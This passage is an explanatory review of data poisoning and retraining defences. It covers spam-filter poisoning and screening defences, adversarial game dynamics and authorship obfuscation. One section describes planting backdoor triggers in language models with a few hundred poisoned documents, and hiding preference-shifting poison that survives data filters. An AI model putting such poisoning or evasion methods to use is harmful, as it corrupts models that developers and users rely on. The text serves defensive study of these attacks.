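An attacker may instead want to block one email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After the client's filter trains on this spam, it is more likely to block the bid.

To test this, the researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets, trained the filter on 5,000 other messages, and varied how much of each target the attacker could guess. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the label of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training data, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed,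 the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

The two attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs to know. A dictionary attack requires knowing only the victim's language, though knowing the victim's jargon would make a shorter word list effective. A focused attack requires a good guess at the content of a future email, which is realistic if bids follow a common template. Neither attack requires access to the filter's weights or the victim's existing mail.

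Dictionary and focused attacks also differ in how easily the operator can notice them. A dictionary attack damages the whole model, so the operator can detect it by testing the retrained filter on ordinary mail. After a focused attack, the filter may do as well as before on everything except the target, which the operator has not yet seen. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. A defender can measure a general loss of accuracy and adjust training to reduce it, but has no obvious way to notice an attack on one input.

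### Screening messages before training

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message's effect on the filter before using it for training. The operator draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail already collected. The operator then trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the 50 test messages. The operator does this for five random draws and discards the new message if it did significant harm on average.

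RONI caught every dictionary attack email in the researchers' test and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, compared with 4.4 fewer for the most harmful ordinary spam message. Both losses are large, since only about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. The losses are this large partly because a single message has a lot of influence when the filter trains on only 20 others.

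The test doesn't show how well RONI would work against subtler attacks. If the attacker split the dictionary over many short emails, each might do no more harm than ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues didn't test separately whether RONI rejects spam disguised with good words. Those messages could also make legitimate mail look worse, but the filter must be retrained on them to recognize the disguise. Screening too strictly might therefore prevent the retraining that defeats good word attacks.

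RONI also takes a lot of computation. Screening 10,000 messages requires at least 50,000 extra training runs, although each run uses only 21 messages. And RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because the harm shows up only on an email that isn't in the test set.

The second defence leaves the attack emails in the training data and moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both scores are too high. The operator trains the filter on half of the data and uses its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. For each possible threshold t, this calculation looks at the messages on the wrong side:

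g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

The operator sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 or 0.10 and the upper one where it is 0.95 or 0.90. In a preliminary test, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". However, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the data, so users would still have had to sort the spam themselves.

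Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that the project adopt RONI. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in *interesting paper*, that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand. Someone training a filter by hand may well leave out a bizarre message containing 90,000 words, but a large mail service cannot rely on anyone looking at the message.

Screening can also fail when the attacker plans for it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past several common methods that remove unusual training examples. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Many older attacks failed against the same defences, so a screening method that stops known attacks may still be easy to evade. These two datasets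 may overstate the usual danger, since *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) rates both as highly vulnerable. Geiping and colleagues explain such failures more generally by noting that an attacker can use the defender's own measure of strangeness, whatever it is, to make poison that looks normal.

### Did anyone poison spam filters in practice?

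In 2006, Graham-Cumming found that companies' views on whether added words could defeat Bayesian filters matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters weren't Bayesian, claimed that they could. Process Software and Paul Graham, who both had Bayesian filters, argued that the tricks had little effect, though Process Software acknowledged that attempts were still very common in spam. Most of these claims were about getting spam delivered, so even if they were correct, they wouldn't show that poisoned training data was blocking legitimate mail.

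The best evidence that misleading text could corrupt a classifier's training data came from a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In two tests, its precision fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%, which means a larger share of the messages it blocked were legitimate. They suggested ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, since an attacker can guess them easily.

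Graham-Cumming tested a different kind of poisoning, meant to make spam look less suspicious. Some filters score how typical a word is of spam by the fraction of spam messages that contain it. Sending many spam messages that each contain one random made-up word increases the total number of spam messages, which lowers the score of every real spam word. His filter automatically trained on its own decisions, so it added all these messages to its data. After 341,700 of them, the share of real spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let through 101 messages. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

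He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, described an attack that took much less effort. POPFile, a filter that Graham-Cumming worked on, counted every repetition of a word, so a word only slightly associated with legitimate email could outweigh everything else in a message if the sender repeated it 1,000 times. They sent three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" in this way. All three got through, and the user then correctly relabelled them as spam. The relabelling changed POPFile's classification of a short, friendly email containing those words from almost certainly legitimate to almost certainly spam.

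In this case, a user's correct feedback turned evasion into poisoning. But Guillion and Graham-Cumming had picked the words to match that one email, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would work by chance. The attack also depended on POPFile counting repetitions of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts a word only once per message. Limiting how many repetitions count, or ignoring more common words, would have stopped it.

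The dictionary attack makes it harder to call poisoning "impractical", because 101 emails did far more damage than Graham-Cumming's 341,700. Those 101 emails would still have been conspicuous. Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimated that 10,000 added words take up about 58 kB, so a 90,000-word email would be roughly half a megabyte. All of these results come from experiments on filters that the researchers ran themselves. They show that poisoning was possible, but neither side of the dispute offered a measured case of it happening to a working mail service.

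Later evidence from Google concerns false labels rather than added words. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts to corrupt Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein worked on Google's defences and could see attacks that outsiders couldn't, but he doesn't say how much damage they did. His account is good evidence that spammers know the filter learns from user reports and try to exploit this, but not that they send correctly labelled spam to get legitimate mail blocked.

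Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or group of users can contribute to the training data. He also advises operators to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and to release the new one only if it correctly labels a fixed set of checked examples. These checks require much less computation than RONI because they test the finished classifier once. They should reveal a dictionary attack, but they would miss a focused attack unless the checked set contained a similar email.

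### Adversarial examples as poison

Adversarial examples made to fool one classifier can also damage another that trains on them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) showed this with images. The researchers took a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes and changed each one slightly, so that an existing network put it in the wrong class. Every picture kept its correct label. A new network trained on the altered pictures classified only 6.25% of ordinary pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy was 94.56% after training on the unaltered pictures, and 90.52% after training on pictures with random changes of the same size.

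Fowl and colleagues explain this by citing Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such alterations contain real features of the wrong class. If an attacker alters pictures of dogs until a network classifies them as cats, a new network trained on those pictures with the label "dog" learns to associate cat features with dogs. It then mistakes ordinary cats for dogs, a pattern that Fowl and colleagues observed. When they relabelled the altered pictures as the wrong class, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The explanation also fits the dictionary attack, in which a filter trains on messages that are labelled as spam but contain features of legitimate mail.

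Adversarial training also uses altered examples with correct labels, but it recalculates the alterations as the network changes, whereas a poisoned network only has to fit one fixed set. Adversarial training defended against this poison, restoring accuracy to 83.01%, but it takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on clean data.

The poison stopped working when the training data included some unaltered pictures:

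| Share of pictures left unaltered | Accuracy, trained on unaltered pictures only | Accuracy, trained on all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.25% |
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

When 10% of the pictures were unaltered, the network did slightly better if it was trained on the poisoned pictures as well than if it was trained on the clean ones alone. This matters for mail because an operator nearly always has many messages that no attacker has touched. But some clean data isn't always enough to protect a spam filter. The dictionary attack damaged SpamBayes even when 99% of its training messages were clean. The two experiments used different kinds of classifier, and Fowl and colleagues made tiny changes to every picture, which has no close equivalent in text. Their results therefore can't be used to predict what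 appended words would do to a neural text classifier.

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning that targets a single input. During training, the defender repeatedly picks some examples as pretend targets, creates poison against them, and trains the network to classify both the poison and the targets correctly. They report that the defence withstands attackers who know about it, but again only for images.

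### Poisoned language models

Recent research on poisoning has focused on language models, which learn from huge amounts of public text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain phrase, the trigger. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

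Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

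SpamBayes' formula suggests why clean data might dilute some kinds of poison and not others. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails raised the raw score of "thermostat" to 0.91. If the filter were trained on a million messages instead of 10,000, and the word were just as common in legitimate mail, the same 101 emails would raise the score to only 0.09. But a made-up word that appears only in the attack emails gets a raw score of 1 no matter how much other mail there is, because no legitimate message contains it. A backdoor trigger resembles the made-up word, while a dictionary attack has to change what the filter has already learned about ordinary words. This is only an analogy, because a language model doesn't learn by counting words this way.

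Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text that outsiders post on other people's web pages gets through the filters that developers use to clean their data.

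In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied whether developers can remove poison from data before training. They instructed one language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that visibly referred to the target or praised it, then trained other models on the remaining answers, which looked harmless. Those models still often named the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion.

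The poison survived ten defences applied to the data, as well as a control that removed 10% of the answers at random. The table shows how often one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target after some of these were applied. In the second defence listed, another language model received a full explanation of the attack and removed suspicious answers.

| Target | Random removal | Informed language model | Every answer reworded | Classifier trained on the poison |
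|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The defences had some effect, even though the attack survived. Rewording the answers greatly reduced the attack for three targets, and the classifier stopped it for Stalin. That classifier had trained on real examples of the poison for all four targets, which a defender would not normally have. The attacker also had a big advantage, because every training example was poisoned in most experiments. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors.

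RONI measures how training on an example affects a model, which none of the ten defences did. It might not help against Phantom Transfer either, since the effect probably builds up over thousands of examples that each do very little.

Neither study trained a spam filter or a moderation classifier, so their results don't show how many poisoned messages would damage one. The attackers in both studies controlled the response the model was learning to give, whereas a spammer whose messages are all labelled correctly controls only the text. Both studies also tested for new behaviour, such as gibberish or a favourite country, and not for legitimate mail that a filter blocks or abuse that it misses. A moderation service built on a poisoned language model might inherit a backdoor, but only if the backdoor survives when developers retrain the model as a classifier, which neither study tested.

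## What happens over repeated rounds of attack and retraining?

After one round of retraining, the attacker can look for new misleading features, and the operator can retrain again. This cycle would soon end if the operator could fix every weakness at once, but each fix usually blocks some innocent messages too, so the operator has to choose which weaknesses to fix.

### A game with two words

Suppose a spammer can get a message past a filter by adding either "meeting" or "invoice". The operator can neutralise a word by raising its weight to zero, but legitimate senders use both words, so neutralising either one makes the filter block 1% of legitimate mail. The operator will accept 1% but not 2%, and so can neutralise only one word at a time.

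| | Spammer adds "meeting" | Spammer adds "invoice" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter neutralises "meeting" | blocked | delivered |
| Filter neutralises "invoice" | delivered | blocked |

If the spammer adds "meeting", the operator's best reply is to retrain the classifier to ignore "meeting". The spammer then switches to "invoice", so the operator retrains it to ignore "invoice" and restores the weight of "meeting". Each retraining stops the current attack, but the spammer can then go back to "meeting", and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

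The amount of spam that gets through depends on who reacts faster. If the operator takes a days to retrain after each switch, and the spammer then takes b days to switch again:

share of spam delivered = a / (a + b)

If an operator takes seven days to respond and a spammer takes one, 7/8 of the spam gets through. If the speeds are reversed, only 1/8 does. Lowd and Meek therefore write that the effectiveness of retraining depends on how quickly each side responds.

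Both sides can also choose at random. Let p be the probability that the filter neutralises "meeting" and q the probability that the spammer adds it:

probability of delivery = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

If the operator sets p to one half, half the messages get through whatever the spammer does. If the spammer sets q to one half, the same is true whatever the operator does. Neither side can then do better by changing its own odds, so p = q = 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium. An operator who favours one word does worse, since at p = 0.7 a spammer who always adds "invoice" gets 70% of messages through.

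The operator has to draw a new word to neutralise for each message, because if the draw is weekly, the spammer can find out which word works that week with a single test message. Even with a new draw each time, a spammer who sends each recipient two copies gets at least one through three quarters of the time. Having more good words also helps the spammer. If n words work equally well, the operator can neutralise m of them, and both sides choose at random, a share 1 − m/n of the spammer's messages gets through. That is 90% when the operator can neutralise 10 of 100 words.

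### Who moves first

Results from richer versions of this game depend heavily on the order of moves. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version that starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which the operator trained as if nobody were attacking it. The spammer then finds the cheapest set of changes that gets each message through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finally, the operator deploys the filter that does best against that strategy.

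In the toy filter, the prize message needs both "meeting" and "agenda" to get through. If the spammer gains 3 from delivery and loses 1 for each added word, adding both words is worthwhile. If the loss is 2 per word, the spammer gives up. An operator who knows these values can predict which messages the spammer will disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues report that in spam experiments their filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. They assume, however, that each side knows everything relevant about the other, and that the spammer believes the filter is unaware of the attack. Lowd and Meek consider it unrealistic to give the attacker complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but no knowledge of the filter's adjustments. The assumption that the spammer doesn't know about these adjustments matters most over repeated rounds. In the two-word game, it means the game stops after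 the operator has neutralised "meeting" and before the spammer switches to "invoice".

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) assume that the spammer can see the final filter. They model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower replies to it. The operator leads by choosing the filter's weights, and the senders follow by changing their messages, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The operator therefore looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after the senders' best reply.

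This assumption is safer when spammers can test the filter, but committing first does not always help the operator. In the two-word game, an operator who openly commits to neutralising one word lets every attack through, while one who openly commits to a fair coin toss for each message lets half through.

Brückner and Scheffer's problem is very hard to solve in general. They show how to find at least a locally optimal solution if, among other conditions, senders can move a message's features anywhere in the feature space. The sender's best reply is then to shift each message in a straight line along the filter's weights. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that this condition excludes the features spam filters typically use, which record only whether a word is present or absent.

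### When a disguise costs something

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) also assumes that the classifier is chosen first, but the people being classified needn't be malicious. In its game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. Another player, Contestant, can then change an input before Jury classifies it, but the change reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance adds 2 more to that payoff than rejection does, so Contestant makes a change only if it subtracts less than 2.

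One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.02. A family will buy up to 99 books to get its child in. If the school sets the cutoff at 200, only families that already had more than 100 books will think it worth reaching. The school admits the right children, though many of their families have to buy books they don't need.

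Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can learn a nearly optimal classifier efficiently if the cost function is separable:

cost of changing x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here c₁ depends only on the original input and c₂ only on the new one. For general cost functions, even getting close to the best result is NP-hard. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming, and also when their estimate of the costs was somewhat wrong.

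The approach relies on features that are hard to fake. A spammer who removes the link to a malicious website defeats the purpose of the message, so a link is useful evidence. Good words are easy to add, especially if the sender can hide them, and raising the cutoff for them would mostly inconvenience honest senders.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) notes that these two Stackelberg models each describe a single exchange. It instead studies a learner who faces a sequence of people and updates the classifier along the way. It compares the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, accounting for how people would have responded to that classifier.

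In practice, who leads can depend on how the operator updates the classifier, as *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows. If senders have time to adapt to each version, the operator leads. If the operator instead keeps reacting to what senders do, the senders can become the leaders, and the process then settles on the equilibrium of a game in which they move first. This helps the operator in some games, including the two-word game, where the player who moves second wins.

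### Retraining until no new disguise appears

The two-word cycle continues partly because the operator forgets. Each time the filter learns about "invoice", it stops guarding against "meeting". Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure that keeps every disguise it has found:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and all stored disguises.
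2. For each malicious message in the original data, compute the attacker's best disguise against this classifier.
3. Store any disguise that is new, with the label "malicious".
4. Repeat until step 2 produces nothing new.

If the number of possible disguises is finite, the procedure must eventually stop. In the researchers' experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. They prove that when it stops:

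loss of the final classifier under attack ≤ its loss on the original data and all stored disguises

The procedure stops only when the attacker's best disguises against the final classifier are already stored. The right-hand side therefore counts every error the attack causes, and possibly others. So a low final training loss guarantees a low loss under this attack, at least for the messages in the training data.

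The guarantee does not ensure that the loss will be low. In the two-word game, the procedure soon stores both disguises, but the filter can still neutralise only one word. If it neutralises "meeting", the spammer's best reply is "invoice". That disguise is already stored, so the procedure stops with the inequality satisfied, even though every attack gets through.

The guarantee also fails if real attackers find better disguises than the computed ones. This is likely, because finding the best disguise is often NP-hard. Li and colleagues prove a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for an approximate search that restarts from many random points. The operator must also keep every stored disguise at full weight. The proof no longer holds if the operator removes some, or reduces their weight to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

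Li and colleagues tested the retraining procedure on Enron mail, using 2,000 words as features. The easier it was for the attacker to change a message, the worse ordinary classifiers did, while retrained ones did about equally well at every level of difficulty. The retrained filters still worked when the researchers had assumed the wrong formula for this difficulty, so the benefit didn't depend on predicting the attacker exactly. But the automated attacks came from the same general search method that had produced the disguised messages used for retraining, so these results are weaker evidence about a new kind of attack. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits without attacks, retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones, but this doesn't show how many false positives retraining causes in mail.

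A smaller test used ten spam and phishing emails that volunteers in an earlier experiment had tried to disguise from a filter. The volunteers did much less damage than the automated attack, and retraining on a model of their behaviour made a filter more robust to the emails they had actually written. Automated attacks may overstate the danger from a typical human spammer, although ten emails are too few to establish this.

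Li and Vorobeychik distinguish this procedure from periodically retraining on new mail and from adding artificial attacks and retraining once, neither of which they think offers much robustness. Retraining in response to real attacks is also slow and expensive, because someone has to label the new messages while spammers are already changing them.

### When does repeated retraining settle down?

Most operators don't compute the attacker's best reply. They retrain on whatever arrives, and what arrives depends partly on the last classifier. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which this process settles down. Let θ be the classifier's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the classifier is in use. Each round of retraining chooses:

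θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A classifier is stable if retraining on the data it attracts produces the same classifier again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable classifier if:

ε < γ / β

The three constants are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data. When the weights change by a distance d, the data moves by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the points in one set to turn it into the other.
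- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply it curves. At a distance d from any point, the loss is at least γd²/2 above the tangent at that point.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. Its slope with respect to the weights changes by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or in the data.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

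A hypothetical filter estimates only θ, the average number of good words in a spam message, so that it can discount those words. Its loss for a message with z good words is (z − θ)²/2. The slope of this loss with respect to θ is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1, and retraining converges if ε is below 1.

Suppose spammers add fewer good words when the filter's estimate θ is higher, averaging 12 − 0.5θ. Then ε is 0.5 and the condition holds. If spammers react twice as strongly, the average is 12 − θ, ε is 1 and the condition fails. The table shows the filter's estimate after each round, starting from zero.

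| Spammers' response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 0.5θ | 0 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 12 − θ | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

In the first case, the estimates approach 8, which is stable because 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8. In the second, they alternate forever unless retraining starts at the stable estimate, 6.

The two-word game fails the condition more severely. When the filter's odds are close to even, a tiny change to the filter can make the spammer switch from always adding "meeting" to always adding "invoice", so no value of ε is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the data changes abruptly at a cutoff and no stable classifier exists. A large population of spammers might respond more gradually, because they notice changes at different times. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulation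 of credit scoring, from which we can't infer ε for a mail service.

The condition is sufficient for convergence. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of its assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge, though it doesn't always. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most modern classifiers, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights.

Data that doesn't react to the classifier makes convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data is unresponsive, the limit on ε rises to γ / ((1 − α)β). In the second case above, suppose half of all spam always has 12 good words, whatever the filter does. The overall average is then 12 − 0.5θ, and the estimates now settle at 8. Unresponsive data can still change for other reasons, such as new topics in the news, and then the stable classifier changes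 too.

### A stable classifier can be a bad one

Stability only means that a classifier is the best one for the data it attracts. Another classifier might attract data that is much easier to classify, but retraining never compares classifiers on the different data each would attract.

Suppose an operator can choose between a lenient spam filter and a strict one that blocks 10 legitimate messages a day. When the lenient filter is in use, it misses 20 disguised spam messages a day, 15 of which the strict filter would also have missed. But spamming is barely profitable, so most spammers would give up if the strict filter were in use. The strict filter would then catch all the remaining spam, and the lenient filter would miss only five messages.

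| Filter in use | Daily errors of the lenient filter on the resulting mail | Daily errors of the strict filter on the resulting mail |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 25 |
| Strict | 5 | 10 |

Retraining compares the filters on mail that has already arrived, so it selects the lenient one in both rows. The lenient filter is the only stable choice, and it makes 20 errors a day. The strict filter would make 10, but an operator who tried it would see the spam disappear, conclude that the filter was needlessly strict, and switch back.

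Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable classifier and the best classifier are close together when the data reacts weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data changes. When the data reacts more strongly, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable classifier has the highest loss of any available classifier whenever ε is above γ/(2β). In that example, retraining reliably converges to the worst classifier when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

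When the filter stops changing from one round to the next, the operator therefore can't assume that retraining has succeeded. Spammers may have given up, or they may have found a disguise that the filter can't block without too many false positives. The operator has to measure how much spam gets through and occasionally try a different filter for long enough to see how senders respond.

### Does robustness survive routine updates?

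So far, each round has included new attacks. Operators also retrain on ordinary data, and this can slowly undo earlier protection even if they never delete anything. Take the naive Bayes filter whose weight for a good word rose from −2.30 to +1.61 after spammers put the word in 1,000 of 10,000 spam messages. The word no longer works, so spammers stop using it. Each month the operator adds 10,000 ordinary spam messages, 20 of which contain the word, and 10,000 legitimate ones, 200 of which contain it. After n months the weight is:

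ln [(1,000 + 20n) / (200 + 200n)]

It falls below zero in the fifth month and reaches −0.74 after a year. A patient spammer could then start using the word again. The operator can prevent this by adding enough copies of the old attacks to each update to keep their share of the training data the same, but the false positives they cause would also continue.

Neural networks don't keep separate counts for each word, so experiments are needed to tell whether they forget in the same way. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, tested this for hate speech, using three neural language models and three sets of tweets labelled for irony, hate and offensive language. Without attacks, the models were 74% to 93% accurate. The researchers then attacked them by replacing important words with words of similar meaning, using 200 altered tweets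 in each run.

Next, they retrained the models on attacked tweets from the irony set, then tested them on other attacked tweets from that set and on attacked tweets from the other two sets. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Model | Irony, before | Irony, after | Hate, before | Hate, after | Offensive, before | Offensive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14.94% | 70.11% | 11.98% | 18.89% | 6.84% | 12.92% |
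| BERT | 12.67% | 78.35% | 13.36% | 21.67% | 7.98% | 16.65% |
| CNERG | 11.00% | 62.98% | 11.86% | 17.45% | 4.58% | 11.83% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 52 to 66 percentage points on the irony set but by only 6 to 9 points on the others. Omar and Mohaisen conclude that its benefits fade as models process new data.

The numbers show only a failure of robustness transfer, in which protection learned on one task barely carried over to two others. The models had little protection to lose on those two, the hate and offensive sets. To show forgetting, the researchers would have had to update the retrained models on ordinary tweets and then repeat the irony attacks. A drop in accuracy from, say, 78% to 30% would have shown that the update removed protection the models once had. Omar and Mohaisen describe this comparison in their theory and call the decline intuitive, but they don't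 report measuring it.

The attacks also replaced words rather than adding them, and the study doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs. A direct test would measure how well the old attacks work before and after several ordinary updates, and include a second model whose updates also contain some of the old attacked examples. If only the first model lost its protection, the operator could fix the problem by keeping those examples in the training data.

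A classifier that kept detecting old attacks would still be vulnerable to new ones. In recent tests, published defences often failed once adaptive attackers searched them for weaknesses.

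## Do people who disguise their writing stay hidden once the classifier is retrained?

Retraining the classifier often exposes people who disguise their writing. It undoes much of the protection that small automatic edits give, and unlike a spammer, someone who has already published a disguised text can't respond with a better disguise. Rewriting the whole text with a language model seems to protect writers better, but it changes more of the meaning, and few researchers have tested it against classifiers retrained on the rewrites.

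### How software guesses who wrote a text

Authorship attribution means working out which of several known people most probably wrote an anonymous text. As *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes it, software compares the text's style with samples from each candidate and picks the closest match. The features it compares include the frequency of small words such as "of" and "the", short runs of characters, part-of-speech patterns, and vocabulary variety. Attribute inference uses similar features to guess traits of the writer, such as age or gender. It is generally easier than naming the author because there are fewer possible answers.

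Many of these features are rates, which limits what a writer can achieve by adding words. Suppose an employee uses "however" eight times in a 1,000-word memo, and her colleagues average two. To match their rate by adding text alone, she would have to write another 3,000 words without using "however". Deleting six of the eight would be much easier. Adding words works better for raising a rate, so she could insert a colleague's favourite phrase four times and match his rate almost exactly.

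She could also add characters that readers can't see, such as zero-width spaces. These change the character sequences that the software measures, but *Occluded Oculus* acknowledges that a platform can easily strip them out. Replaced words and restructured sentences are harder to undo. According to *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), earlier experiments showed that people can evade attribution software and, to a lesser degree, imitate a particular person.

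A writer can also imitate a group. In *A4NT*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017) trained a neural network to rewrite teenagers' blog posts in the style of adults, and adults' posts in the style of teenagers. They trained it to fool a classifier that predicts the writer's age group, with a penalty for changing the original meaning. On whole documents, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.88 to between 0.08 and 0.32, depending on the version of the network. Random guessing would score 0.54. The version that hid age best also changed the meaning most, and even the mildest version sometimes changed it, for example by turning "work out" into "go out".

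A score of 0.08 is not necessarily better for the writer than 0.54, because the classifier was nearly always wrong. Anyone who knew that a post had been through A4NT could reverse the classifier's answer and usually be right. Retraining on rewritten posts would probably make the same correction automatically, so the writer is safest when the classifier can only guess. Shetty and colleagues also tried ten other classifiers, whose average score fell from 0.85 to between 0.19 and 0.53. The disguise therefore works against software it wasn't designed to fool, but those classifiers had learned from ordinary posts, so the result doesn't show whether it survives retraining.

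### Fifteen bloggers and two disguises

*A Girl Has A Name, And It's ...* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) tested retraining directly. The study used 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, 80 for training and 20 for testing. Its attributor, the program that names an author, measured 555 features of style and combined the votes of 50 decision trees. It named the right blogger for 76.7% of undisguised posts, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

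The researchers disguised posts with two automatic tools. DS-PAN follows fixed rules to swap synonyms, expand or contract phrases such as "I'm", and delete linking words and remarks in brackets. Mutant-X changes words over many rounds and keeps the changes that lower an attributor's confidence about who the author is without losing too much of the meaning. Mutant-X had an advantage because the attributor it used to choose changes was the same kind that the researchers then used in the test.

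They trained the attributor on different sets of posts. When a set combined disguises, they kept the total at 1,200 posts so that a larger training set couldn't explain an improvement. The table shows how often the attributor identified the right blogger, with a column for each training set and a row for each kind of test post.

| Test posts | Trained on undisguised posts | Trained on DS-PAN | Trained on Mutant-X | Trained on both disguises | Trained on all three kinds |
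|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 76.7% | 57.3% | 72.0% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| DS-PAN | 50.7% | 68.6% | 48.5% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| Mutant-X | 44.3% | 57.3% | 75.7% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Average of the two disguises | 47.5% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 65.0% |

The disguises cut average accuracy from 76.7% to 47.5%, and training on both raised it to 66.4%. An attributor trained on the exact disguise did better still, with 68.6% for DS-PAN and 75.7% for Mutant-X. One way to compare such results is to calculate how much of the lost accuracy retraining restores:

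share restored = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy before) / (accuracy on undisguised posts − accuracy before)

Retraining the classifier on text disguised with the same tool recovered 69% of the performance lost to DS-PAN and 97% of that lost to Mutant-X. Mutant-X hid the bloggers better at first, but gave them almost no protection once the investigator knew which tool they had used.

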